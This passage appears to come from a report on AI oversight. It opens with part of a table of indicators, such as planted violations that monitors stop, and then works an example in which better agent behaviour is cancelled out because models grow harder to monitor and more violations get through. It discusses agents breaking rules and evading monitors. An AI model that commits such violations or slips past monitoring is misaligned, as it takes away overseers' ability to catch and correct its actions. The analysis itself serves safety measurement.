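| Planted violations that monitors stop in time | A smaller share in newer models or longer tasks | A stable or larger share |
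| Known misuse, restricted and unrestricted models together | Total harm and the unrestricted share both rising | Total harm falling, even if the unrestricted share rises |

Some measures can improve while others worsen, and the formula for unstopped violations shows how to combine those that concern agents. Suppose training cuts the hourly violation rate by 60%, about as much as the rate of severe harm fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Over the same period, models become harder to monitor, and the share of violations that monitors stop falls from 90% to 75%. The share that gets through then rises from 10% to 25%, which cancels the improvement in behaviour (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). Any increase in the length of tasks would then add to the number of unstopped violations, even though the model behaved much better.
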